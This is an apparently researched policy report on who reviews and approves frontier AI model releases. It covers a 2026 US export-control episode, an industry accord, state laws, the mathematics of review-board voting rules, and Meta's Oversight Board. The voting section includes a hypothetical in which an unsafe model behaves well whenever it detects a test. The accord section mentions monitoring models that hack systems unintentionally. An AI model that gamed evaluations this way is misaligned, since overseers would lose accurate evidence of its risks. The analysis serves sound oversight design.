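Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. The law firm does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

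House members sent Lutnick questions about the order on 18 June. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have it struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never need to decide whether they were lawful.

#### How it ended, and how long it lasted

When Lutnick let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, he also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In a letter of 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Spencer Fane, the letter recorded three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on release standards, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to expand early access for government testers and have its technical staff work alongside them.

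Commerce reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter therefore worked more like a conditional approval than a finding that the original order had been wrong.

Published figures for the length of the suspension differ mostly because people counted to different dates or rounded. Lutnick imposed the controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, which matches the 18 days reported by Spencer Fane. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, which matches De Mooy's figure of 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds down to two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* rounds up to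 roughly three. Mythos 5 was unavailable for about two weeks to the organisations that Lutnick exempted on 26 June.

If Lutnick had done nothing after 12 June, the licence requirement would have continued, because he had imposed it "until further notice". Under the executive order, by contrast, a developer that hears nothing can go ahead.

The suspension also changed what "voluntary" means under that order. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already said in early June that it would comply with the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI later that month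 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just seen Anthropic lose its best product in one evening, and it limited the model for about two weeks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". As the National Law Review sets out, it has four layers:

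1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including any tendency to hack into systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

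None of the four layers can compel a company, because the accord has no legal force. It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company could break its promise and drop its auditor without violating any law.

The fourth layer comes closest to power over releases, because a board can overrule management. But the accord sets no rule for what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A committee can stop a release only if the company's own rules allow it, as OpenAI's rules do for its Safety and Security Committee.

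The auditors' position is even weaker. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might assess controls it helped to design. Desai would benefit from stricter standards because she runs a firm that sells AI assurance, but the gap she describes is real. The accord also does not require anyone to publish audit results.

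After a further meeting with the government, the companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An independent oversight committee would meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they were keeping to the accord. Both before and after that meeting, a developer can still release a model that an auditor has reported as dangerous.

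### State laws and embedded evaluators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on new models when they deploy them. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but neither office can refuse a release.

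SB 53 does give some legal force to a developer's own rules, because a large developer that breaks its published framework can face those penalties. If Larkfield's framework bars it from releasing a model before a certain test, releasing the model without that test violates state law. Larkfield can change the framework, but it has to publish the new version and explain any material change, which makes it harder to drop a safety rule quietly just before a launch.

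*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies verify their claims. This approach produces evidence that legislators can use later, when they know more about the risks. The paper also credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois' SB 315 also appears to leave release decisions to the developer, since verifying a company's claims does not require the power to block its product.

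Two other Californian bills deal more directly with outside reviewers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits. If a certifier refused, the developer would have gone without that defence, but the certifier could not have kept the model off the market. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by an auditor. That might have helped a company's board to trust an audit, but it would not have let the auditor block a release.

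In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could learn about a model months before release and see how staff use it, which is difficult for ordinary auditors. It is unclear how many evaluators there will be, and neither pledge is known to include a veto. Without one, they could warn the company or, if their contracts allowed it, the public.

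The table leaves out disclosure duties and compares only what each arrangement can do about a release.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Who decides on the release | Does the decision bind? | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 60 experts, 27 national representatives and the AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, with fines | The model stays on the market |
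| Executive Order 14409 | Several agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models count | The developer | No | The developer can release it, though the secret framework may add steps |
| Commerce's June 2026 letter | One department | The Commerce Secretary | Yes, with civil and criminal penalties | Foreign nationals stay barred |
| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company | No | The company can release it |
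| California's SB 53 | Two state offices | The developer | No, but the developer must follow its own framework | The developer can release it |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, as introduced | Private certifiers (SB 813) and enrolled auditors (AB 1405) | The developer | No | The developer can release it, without SB 813's legal defence |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Unclear | Apparently the developer | Apparently not | The developer can release it |
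| Embedded evaluators | Unclear | Apparently the company | Apparently not | The company can release it |

### Should outside approval be compulsory?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Anthropic objected to the June order, which came in a surprise letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow way around its safeguards would, if applied to everyone, essentially halt new releases across the industry. A company can consistently support a good licensing system and object to an order issued this way.

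Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewers should be independent of both AI companies and the government's security agencies. She also argues that a safety system should not depend on who is chief executive, and that a review without consequences is not real oversight. Drug companies must run trials under a public agency's rules, while AI developers mostly test their own products. Even METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and publishes its findings, gets computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. Hatheway proposes a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computing power and steady funding.

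That would provide better evidence, but compulsory approval also needs rules for who decides when the institutes disagree and what a developer should do in the meantime.

People who would leave release decisions to companies can cite the June suspension. The government stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users and gave the company no written details of its concern. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic's new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so some of the disruption continued after the order ended. Kessler, whose bureau imposed the suspension, told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

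Reviewers may also not yet be able to judge whether a model is safe. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secret framework partly by arguing that there isn't much in it to hide. It says that nobody can certify a model as safe, and that the review is useful mainly because it shows the government what is coming. If so, compulsory approval would require officials to sign off on something they cannot measure, and they might reasonably respond by refusing too much or approving everything. But companies have the same trouble measuring the risk, and they gain more from a release than officials do.

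The Blaze claims that a 30-day pause gives Chinese developers time to steal from American companies and catch up, and that American companies should respond to the threat by going faster. The argument about theft is weak, because a model's weights sit on the developer's servers whether or not customers can use it. How much a pause slows American developers depends on what it covers. If staff can keep using the model to build the next one, delaying the public release costs revenue but barely slows research. If the leaked limits on staff use are accurate, each review could slow research as well, which would make the objection much stronger.

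Some proposals fall between compulsory approval and the present arrangements. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time. The National Law Review suggests that Congress could require internal controls, independent testing and a board committee without prescribing technical details that would soon be out of date. Companies would then have to undergo the audit, but they would still decide what to do about its findings.

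The president opposes binding AI rules and could veto a federal bill that took this decision away from them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, so even if they all agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

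## How do the number of reviewers and the voting rule change the result?

Suppose a law required outside approval and gave Larkfield's five reviewers the final say. How often they let a dangerous model through would depend on how well they spotted danger and how many of them had to agree. The second effect is easy to calculate if the reviewers judge independently, meaning that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

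### Counting approvals

Let $n$ be the number of reviewers, $k$ the number of approvals the voting rule requires, and $p$ the probability that any one reviewer approves. The probability that the body approves is

$$P=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $j$ approvals, where $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose the $j$ reviewers who approve. The sum covers every number of approvals that satisfies the rule.

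As an invented example, suppose each of five reviewers independently approves a safe model, meaning one that should be deployed, with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Under majority rule, an unsafe model passes with three, four or five approvals. There are ten ways to choose three reviewers from five, so the probability of exactly three approvals is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%. Exactly four approvals adds 0.64% and all five adds 0.03%, for a total of 5.8%.

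| Approvals needed | Safe model approved | Unsafe model approved |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 59.0% | 0.03% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| Two of five | 99.95% | 26.3% |
| One of five | Nearly 100% | 67.2% |

Requiring all five reviewers to approve, instead of four, blocks another 33 of every 100 safe models but less than one more of every 100 unsafe ones.

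Adding reviewers makes unanimity even worse. If twenty reviewers of the same quality must all agree, a safe model passes only 12.2% of the time (0.9²⁰), because each extra reviewer might object without cause. But if only eleven of the twenty must agree, almost every safe model passes, while only about 0.06% of unsafe ones do, roughly a hundredth of the rate for a majority of five.

The result also depends on how many reviewers attend. With the same invented figures, three reviewers who need two votes to approve a model would approve 10.4% of unsafe models, nearly twice as many as five reviewers who need three. Two votes out of three may be enough for OpenAI's committee.

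### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet explained why adding voters can make a majority vote more accurate. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, all are equally reliable and they judge independently, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time with five voters, 83% with 21 and 98% with 101.

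The theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right 40% of the time, those same percentages are the chances that the majority is wrong. A board can therefore be reliable in general but very unreliable on one kind of model. Suppose Larkfield's model is unsafe but behaves well whenever it detects a test, so each reviewer has a 60% chance of approving it. A majority of five reviewers would approve it 68% of the time, and adding 16 more reviewers would raise that to 83%.

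Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) cautions that votes may not be independent even when voters don't influence one another. A secret ballot stops Boris from copying Amara, but both may have read the same misleading test report, learned the same methods, or worked under the same deadline in the same noisy room. Such common causes usually make people right or wrong on the same cases.

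Reviewers who share a report, methods and a deadline might still judge independently once those common causes are held fixed. But if the report is misleading, each reviewer who relies on it is then more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other condition. Dietrich (2008) argues that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore prefers a weaker theorem, which assumes only that reviewers face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Under this theorem, larger groups are still more likely to be right, but even a huge group can be wrong.

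### When reviewers err together

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that several reviewers make together because they share evidence, methods or training. To see how much these matter, suppose that 30% of the time all five of Larkfield's reviewers adopt a single judgement, perhaps because they all rely on the same laboratory. That judgement is as good as any one reviewer's, so it approves an unsafe model with probability 0.2. The other 70% of the time they judge independently, as before. The chance that all five approve an unsafe model is now

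$$0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.00032\approx 6.0\%$$

It was 0.03% when they were independent, so false approvals are nearly 190 times as common. Almost all of them come from the shared judgement, and adding reviewers who share it too would never bring the rate below 6%. The majority rule suffers less in proportion, with false approvals rising from 5.8% to 10.1%. (Correlation also means fewer lone dissenters, so unanimity approves 68% of safe models instead of 59%.)

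A unanimous vote is also much weaker evidence of safety when reviewers' judgements overlap. Five approvals are about 1,845 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one if the reviewers are independent, but only 11 times as likely with the 30% overlap. Four approvals and one refusal are still 51 times as likely for a safe model, because a split vote cannot come from a single shared judgement. In this example, the body should therefore trust a model approved by four of the five reviewers more than a model approved by all five.

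According to *When Consensus Acquits*, a court whose judges have been bribed or pressured is hardest to tell from an honest one when its verdict is unanimous. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which apparently acquitted defendants when all the judges wanted to convict.

An AI oversight body probably shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin, because the paradox depends on reviewers sharing all of their evidence or none of it, and real reviewers usually share some. But a chair who sees five quick approvals could reasonably ask whether all five reviewers read the same report. It would be better to give reviewers different evidence from the start, for instance by having two laboratories test the model. This matters especially if some reviewers are AI systems with similar training.

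### Committees, chains and second chances

Larkfield could also send the model to its reviewers one at a time. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares three ways to screen projects. In a committee, everyone evaluates every project, and approval requires a fixed number of votes. A hierarchy is a chain of approvals like the one in section 1. In a polyarchy, a project that one unit rejects can go to another, and a single approval is enough.

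A hierarchy approves the same projects as a unanimous committee, but with fewer reviews. Under the original figures, which assume that reviewers are independent, a hierarchy of five conducts about 1.2 reviews of an unsafe model on average, because a reviewer usually rejects it early. It conducts about 4.1 reviews of a safe model, while a committee of five always conducts five. But a hierarchy is slower, and Sah and Stiglitz point out that delays can make a project less valuable, for instance when a competitor gets there first.

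Larkfield can make the chain of approvals less strict by using a majority vote at each level. If three separate boards of five must approve in turn, each by majority, a safe model passes 97.5% of the time and an unsafe one passes about 0.02% of the time. If all fifteen reviewers had to agree, only 21% of safe models would pass. These figures hold only if the three boards judge independently, which is unlikely if each receives the previous board's report.

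Private certification of the kind in California's SB 813 could become a polyarchy, though few people would design one to protect the public. If Larkfield can apply to five certifiers in turn and needs only one to agree, an unsafe model will be certified 67% of the time. Banning developers from reapplying after a refusal, or at least requiring them to disclose it, would remove most of the problem.

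Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, thought the conditions in which polyarchies do better were the more plausible ones. But they were writing about economic projects, and a firm that backs a bad project mostly loses its own money. An unsafe deployment can hurt people who had no part in the decision, which makes false approvals more serious.

#### The unilateralist's curse

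*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases in which any of several agents can, on their own, take an action that affects them all. Even if every agent cares only about the common good, they will act too often as a group, because the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, and the others' more cautious judgement doesn't prevent it.

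If twenty developers could each publish a similar model for anyone to download, and each independently has a 0.2 probability of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 98.8% chance that at least one will publish it. An oversight body with power over only one developer cannot stop the other nineteen. To address this problem, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone.

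*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without society's consent often do good. It quotes the original paper's admission that the principle of conformity does not clearly do well when tested against history. This is a good reason to doubt conformity as a general habit, but a weaker objection to conformity in decisions to release a model's weights, because a developer can delay a release but cannot undo it.

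Oversight bodies that require unanimous approval face the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Any one reviewer can block a deployment, so the most pessimistic reviewer decides and the body blocks too often. This is why the twenty careful reviewers approved so few safe models.

### Which rule is best?

To find the best voting rule, Sah and Stiglitz combine the costs of the two mistakes and the share of unsafe proposals into one number, which they call $\beta$. In the terms of AI deployment, it is

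$$\beta=\frac{\text{share of unsafe proposals}\times\text{cost of a false approval}}{\text{share of safe proposals}\times\text{cost of a false block}}$$

The body should approve a model when the votes are at least $\beta$ times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. For $k$ approvals from $n$ independent reviewers, that ratio is

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)^{n-k}$$

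where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that one reviewer approves a safe model and an unsafe model. With Larkfield's reviewers, the ratio is 1.4 for three approvals, 51 for four and 1,845 for five. Now suppose that one proposal in ten is unsafe and that a false approval does 100 times as much harm as a false block. Then $\beta$ is about 11. Three approvals are too few and four are enough, so four of five is the best rule.

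The table shows how many times worse a false approval must be than a false block before each stricter rule becomes the best. If the ratio is below the figure for four of five, a majority or looser rule is best.

| Share of proposals that are unsafe | Four of five | All five | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 141 | About 5,100 | About 183,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 13 | 461 | About 16,600 |
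| 1 in 2 | 1.4 | 51 | About 1,850 |

Nobody can measure precisely how much worse a false approval is than a false block, and people's estimates will differ by a factor of ten or more. But each voting rule is best across a wide range of estimates. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, requiring four of five reviewers to approve is the best rule whether a false approval is 20 or 400 times as bad as a false block, so two reviewers who disagree strongly about the stakes could still agree on the rule.

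A board may need a stricter voting rule for more dangerous models. If a model can help with only minor crimes, a majority vote may be enough. If it could help someone start a pandemic, a false approval might be thousands of times worse than a false block, which would justify requiring unanimity or refusing outright. If a developer tests thoroughly before it applies, a smaller share of its proposals will be unsafe, so its reviewers can use a looser rule, but the developer would then have less reason to test.

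Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that this number should grow more slowly than the committee. At the same stakes as before ($\beta$ of 11), increasing the committee from five reviewers to 20 changes the best rule from four approvals to 13. The 13-of-20 rule approves 99.96% of safe models and about one unsafe model in 66,000, provided the 20 reviewers are independent.

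If reviewers' errors are correlated, for example because they all trusted the same laboratory, there may be no voting rule that justifies approving a model. Suppose a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false block and one proposal in ten is unsafe. Approval is then justified only if the votes give a likelihood ratio above $\beta = 111$ in favor of safety. Five independent approvals easily exceed that. With the 30% overlap, the highest ratio any vote can reach is 51, from a four-to-one split, so the five reviewers should refuse every model or find new evidence.

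### Why a reviewer might vote against her own evidence

All these figures assume that reviewers vote according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that rational jurors may vote against their own evidence under a unanimity rule. This result applies to Larkfield's reviewers if release needs all five votes.

Amara, one of five reviewers, has tested the model's security and found something worrying. All five want to release safe models and stop unsafe ones. They vote simultaneously, without having talked, and Amara has to decide whether to vote no.

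1. Her vote changes the result only if the other four approve. If any of them refuses, the model is blocked whatever she does.
2. She should therefore vote as if the other four had approved, because in every other case her vote makes no difference.
3. If those four voted on their own evidence, there are four good findings against her one bad one. Such a mix is 51 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one.
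4. At the stakes above, a ratio of 11 is enough to justify release. So she votes yes, although her own evidence says no.

Amara votes yes because of what she can correctly infer from the others' votes, not because she is lazy or giving in to pressure. She has this reason to vote yes exactly when four of five would be a better rule than unanimity. If a false approval were so terrible that only five good findings could justify release, she would vote no, in line with her own finding.

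But the other reviewers can reason the same way. If everyone approved regardless of their findings, a yes vote would contain no information, and Amara would have to go back to her own evidence. In equilibrium, reviewers with good findings always approve and reviewers with bad findings sometimes do. With five reviewers and a $\beta$ of 11, a reviewer with bad findings approves about 12% of the time. Unsafe models then pass 0.23% of the time, compared with 0.03% if all reviewers voted on their own findings, and safe models pass 63% of the time, compared with 59%.

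At this size, strategic votes help slightly because they correct for a rule that is too strict. If a false block counts as 1 unit of loss and a false approval as 100, the average loss per proposal falls from 0.37 to 0.35. Larkfield would gain far more by changing the rule to four of five, which would lower the average loss to 0.14.

Under unanimity with twenty reviewers, unsafe models pass 0.49% of the time, more than twice as often as with five reviewers, and safe models pass only 55% of the time. Each reviewer knows that 19 approvals would outweigh her own doubts, so a worried reviewer now approves about 71% of the time. The rise in unsafe approvals matches Feddersen and Pesendorfer's finding that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person when the verdict must be unanimous.

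Sah and Stiglitz had considered strategic voting a decade earlier and saw no problem with it. They found that, under fairly mild conditions, following the evidence was better than voting against it. They did not consider a member who approves regardless of her evidence, as Amara is tempted to do.

#### Translating from juries to deployments

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors must all agree to convict, or the defendant goes free. If Larkfield's reviewers must all agree to approve an AI model, approval corresponds to conviction, and approving an unsafe model corresponds to convicting an innocent person.

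In some oversight bodies, by contrast, a model is deployed unless the reviewers halt it. If all five must vote for a halt, halting corresponds to conviction in the jury result, and strategic voting encourages reviewers to mistakenly block a safe model. A reviewer who thinks the model is safe may vote to stop it, because her vote matters only if the other four are worried. The published terms of OpenAI's committee don't specify whether a model needs the committee's approval or is deployed unless the committee halts it, so strategic voting there could encourage either mistake.

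The result also depends on what happens after a split vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials to the model, so a split jury does not simply acquit. He finds conditions in which jurors do best to vote honestly, and unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule. For Larkfield, the equivalent would be a board that needs five votes to approve and five to refuse, and orders new tests otherwise. Amara's no could then send a model back for testing when the other four vote to approve it, or complete a unanimous refusal when they vote against it. The second possibility gives her a reason to vote on her evidence. Coughlan reaches the same conclusion for jurors who can talk before they vote, as most reviewers can.

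### What people do in the laboratory

Amara's reasoning is subtle, and real people might not follow it. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this with groups of three and six who faced a decision like a jury's. The experiment varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

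The experiment supports the claim that unanimity changes how people vote, but not Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction that it leads to more wrongful convictions than majority rule. The groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity. A board of three to six reviewers that wants very few false approvals could still reasonably choose unanimity, accepting that some reviewers will vote yes despite having doubts.

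Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found strategic voting even when participants weren't told how reliable their information was. This matters because reviewers, unlike participants in other laboratory experiments, don't know the exact odds. But reviewers of AI systems also have reputations to protect. If Amara approves a model against her own test results and it causes harm, she will have to explain her vote, and it will be hard to defend at a hearing by saying that it only mattered if the others had approved. Requiring reviewers to record their findings before they vote would make votes against their own findings rarer and easier to detect.

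Voting in turn may also change how people vote. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared simultaneous and sequential votes under both unanimity and majority rule, and found that people behaved quite differently when they voted in turn, even though in theory this shouldn't remove the incentive to vote strategically. If Larkfield's reviewers vote one after another, the last will know how the others voted before she votes.

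## How do reviewers reach agreement before they vote?

Most reviewers talk before they vote, and the discussion may settle the matter. Outsiders rarely see these discussions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, keeps its proceedings confidential. The best-documented group of private reviewers with binding power over a company is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has no power over AI models, but in the second half of 2026 its members urged AI companies to set up a similar board.

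### From an appeal to a ruling

A standard case goes through six steps under the Oversight Board's charter (2023) and bylaws (2025). The Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), which is not legally binding, adds some detail.

1. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals asks for a review, or Meta refers a case that it finds significant and difficult. Staff and a committee of members draw up a shortlist. Meta's lawyers can strike out cases that fall outside the board's remit, such as those that could expose the company to prosecution. The committee then chooses by majority vote.
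2. Staff assign the case to five members, normally at random. At least one has to come from the region that the post mainly affects.
3. The panel collects statements from the user and Meta, and can consult outside experts. It can ask Meta for more information, which Meta may refuse on several grounds, including privacy and legal privilege.
4. The five members deliberate in private and try to reach consensus. If they can't, a majority decides.
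5. A panelist drafts a written decision with reasons, including those of any members who disagree.
6. The draft goes to the whole board. If a majority of all members ask for another review, a new panel takes the case. Otherwise the board publishes the decision, and Meta has seven days to carry it out.

Three members of a panel can make a decision that binds Meta unless eleven of the board's about 20 members want the case reviewed again. If they do, the full board passes the case to a new panel of five instead of ruling on it. The possibility of another review gives a panel a reason to listen to colleagues outside it.

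All five panelists must take part, and nobody may abstain. In section 1, Dalia and Emil could prevent a decision by staying away, but here the panel would reschedule or someone would replace them. An odd number of votes also prevents a tie between two options. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reports that some people suggested 41 members instead of 40 for this reason when the company consulted the public on the board's design. A panel of five could still split two, two and one, because it has a third option of leaving a post up behind a warning screen.

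### Rulings and recommendations

A ruling binds Meta only on the post in question, and only if carrying it out would not break the law. Meta also looks for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether it has the technical capacity to act on them. Anything broader, such as a change to Meta's rules or the software that enforces them, is a recommendation, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but can refuse.

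The board used both powers in 2023, after Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence in a video. It ordered Meta to take the video down. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor on the board, recalls in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that members feared Hun Sen would throw Facebook out of the country. Meta complied anyway, but it declined the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts.

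The Oversight Board's co-chairs report that Meta has kept its promise to follow the board's case rulings. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) makes this part of its case for similar bodies elsewhere. By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 rulings and 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of its recommendations "either whole or in part" (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*).

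That figure is often quoted without the qualification that it includes partial adoption. The Oversight Board's report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. This wording overstates Meta's compliance, because a company can adopt a recommendation in part by carrying out the easy half and dropping the rest. Meta's own headline figure measures responses, which can include refusals. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations to which Meta had responded by the end of 2025.

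Yoshino says that before he joined the board he kept asking whether its decisions would be binding, but he now thinks its recommendations have had more effect. Many rulings corrected mistakes that Meta would have admitted as soon as someone senior looked. In one case, moderators had left up a post that used a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag to urge trans people to kill themselves. The ruling removed that post, and the board also recommended that Meta get better at spotting such coded messages, which could affect many others.

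Meta's example doesn't show that soft power is enough for an AI oversight body. Meta could accept most recommendations at its own pace and without giving up much. A company advised to hold back a finished model would have to give up far more, and it would have to respond before the launch.

### Speed, scope and money

A user may wait six months for an Oversight Board decision, because the board's committee has up to 90 days to select a case and the panel then aims to decide within another 90. The board ruled on Hun Sen's January 2023 speech at the end of June, for example. An expedited case takes at most 30 days and skips the full-board vote. Meta has to refer the case or agree to the faster procedure, and the co-chairs decide whether to take a referral. Expedited review was in the bylaws from early on, but the board had never used it by the time it revised the procedure.

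Elections move too fast even for that. On 20 October 2026, five days before Brazil's presidential runoff, the board issued a public statement criticising Meta for "recurrent enforcement failures" around the US midterms and the Brazilian election, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). A day earlier, Brazil's top electoral court had given Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating the two candidates equally.

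The board also sees very little of what Meta does. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board from inside the company, guesses that it takes one case in 100,000, if that. She thinks critics make too much of this, since many of the other cases are simple errors that Meta is happy to reverse. But some of the limits come from Meta. The bylaws exclude private messages and everything on WhatsApp, and although the board has begun to review decisions to disable accounts, Meta has to agree to each extension. (Meta can't take away a power it has already granted without the consent of two-thirds of the members.)

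Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to pay more. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to fund the board through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* cites a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta had been considering whether to abandon the board. The trust protects members from punishment for a single decision, but they still know that the company they criticise will decide whether the board exists in 2029.

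### What the board's members want from AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos argued in July 2026 that AI companies should set up independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. They want such a body to have irrevocable funding and control over its own membership. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The body would judge the company against standards that the company cannot change for convenience, such as international human rights law. Some of its decisions would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. They also object that outsiders cannot read the agreement under which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust operates.

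Nine days later the board published a study of ten AI models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The researchers had asked the models for content such as protest materials and satire about various governments. The models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech, and often cited local laws, although the researchers sent the requests from Australia. The board asked companies to disclose how they respond when governments try to influence a model's output, including during review before deployment. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the board has no formal way to influence these companies, and that only Meta has publicly shown interest in working with it.

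By late August Yoshino had grown more pessimistic about a shared board. He had asked people at other technology companies about joining Meta's board, and they had declined. They saw it as Meta's and expected Meta to get any credit. They could also read its published opinions for free, so they had no reason to pay for it. He concludes that if one AI company founds a board, its rivals won't join, and each company will need its own. He would prefer companies to pay into a common system from the start, with more than one body so that none becomes too powerful. But he expects them to wait for a crisis before acting, because Meta's board was created in response to one.

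In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, another member, criticised the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its model to have. She objected that it gives users no way to contest a harmful answer or an unexplained refusal, and that no outsider reviews how the company applies it. She admits that the Oversight Board's own powers are "sharply limited". *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), published in September, covers what independent oversight of frontier AI has to get right. On 1 October the board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers.

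### Would the procedure work before a release?

Yoshino and Lemos call many of the board's structural principles "eminently portable", and they are probably right about funding, terms and published reasons. The case procedure is harder to transfer because it starts with a post that is already public.

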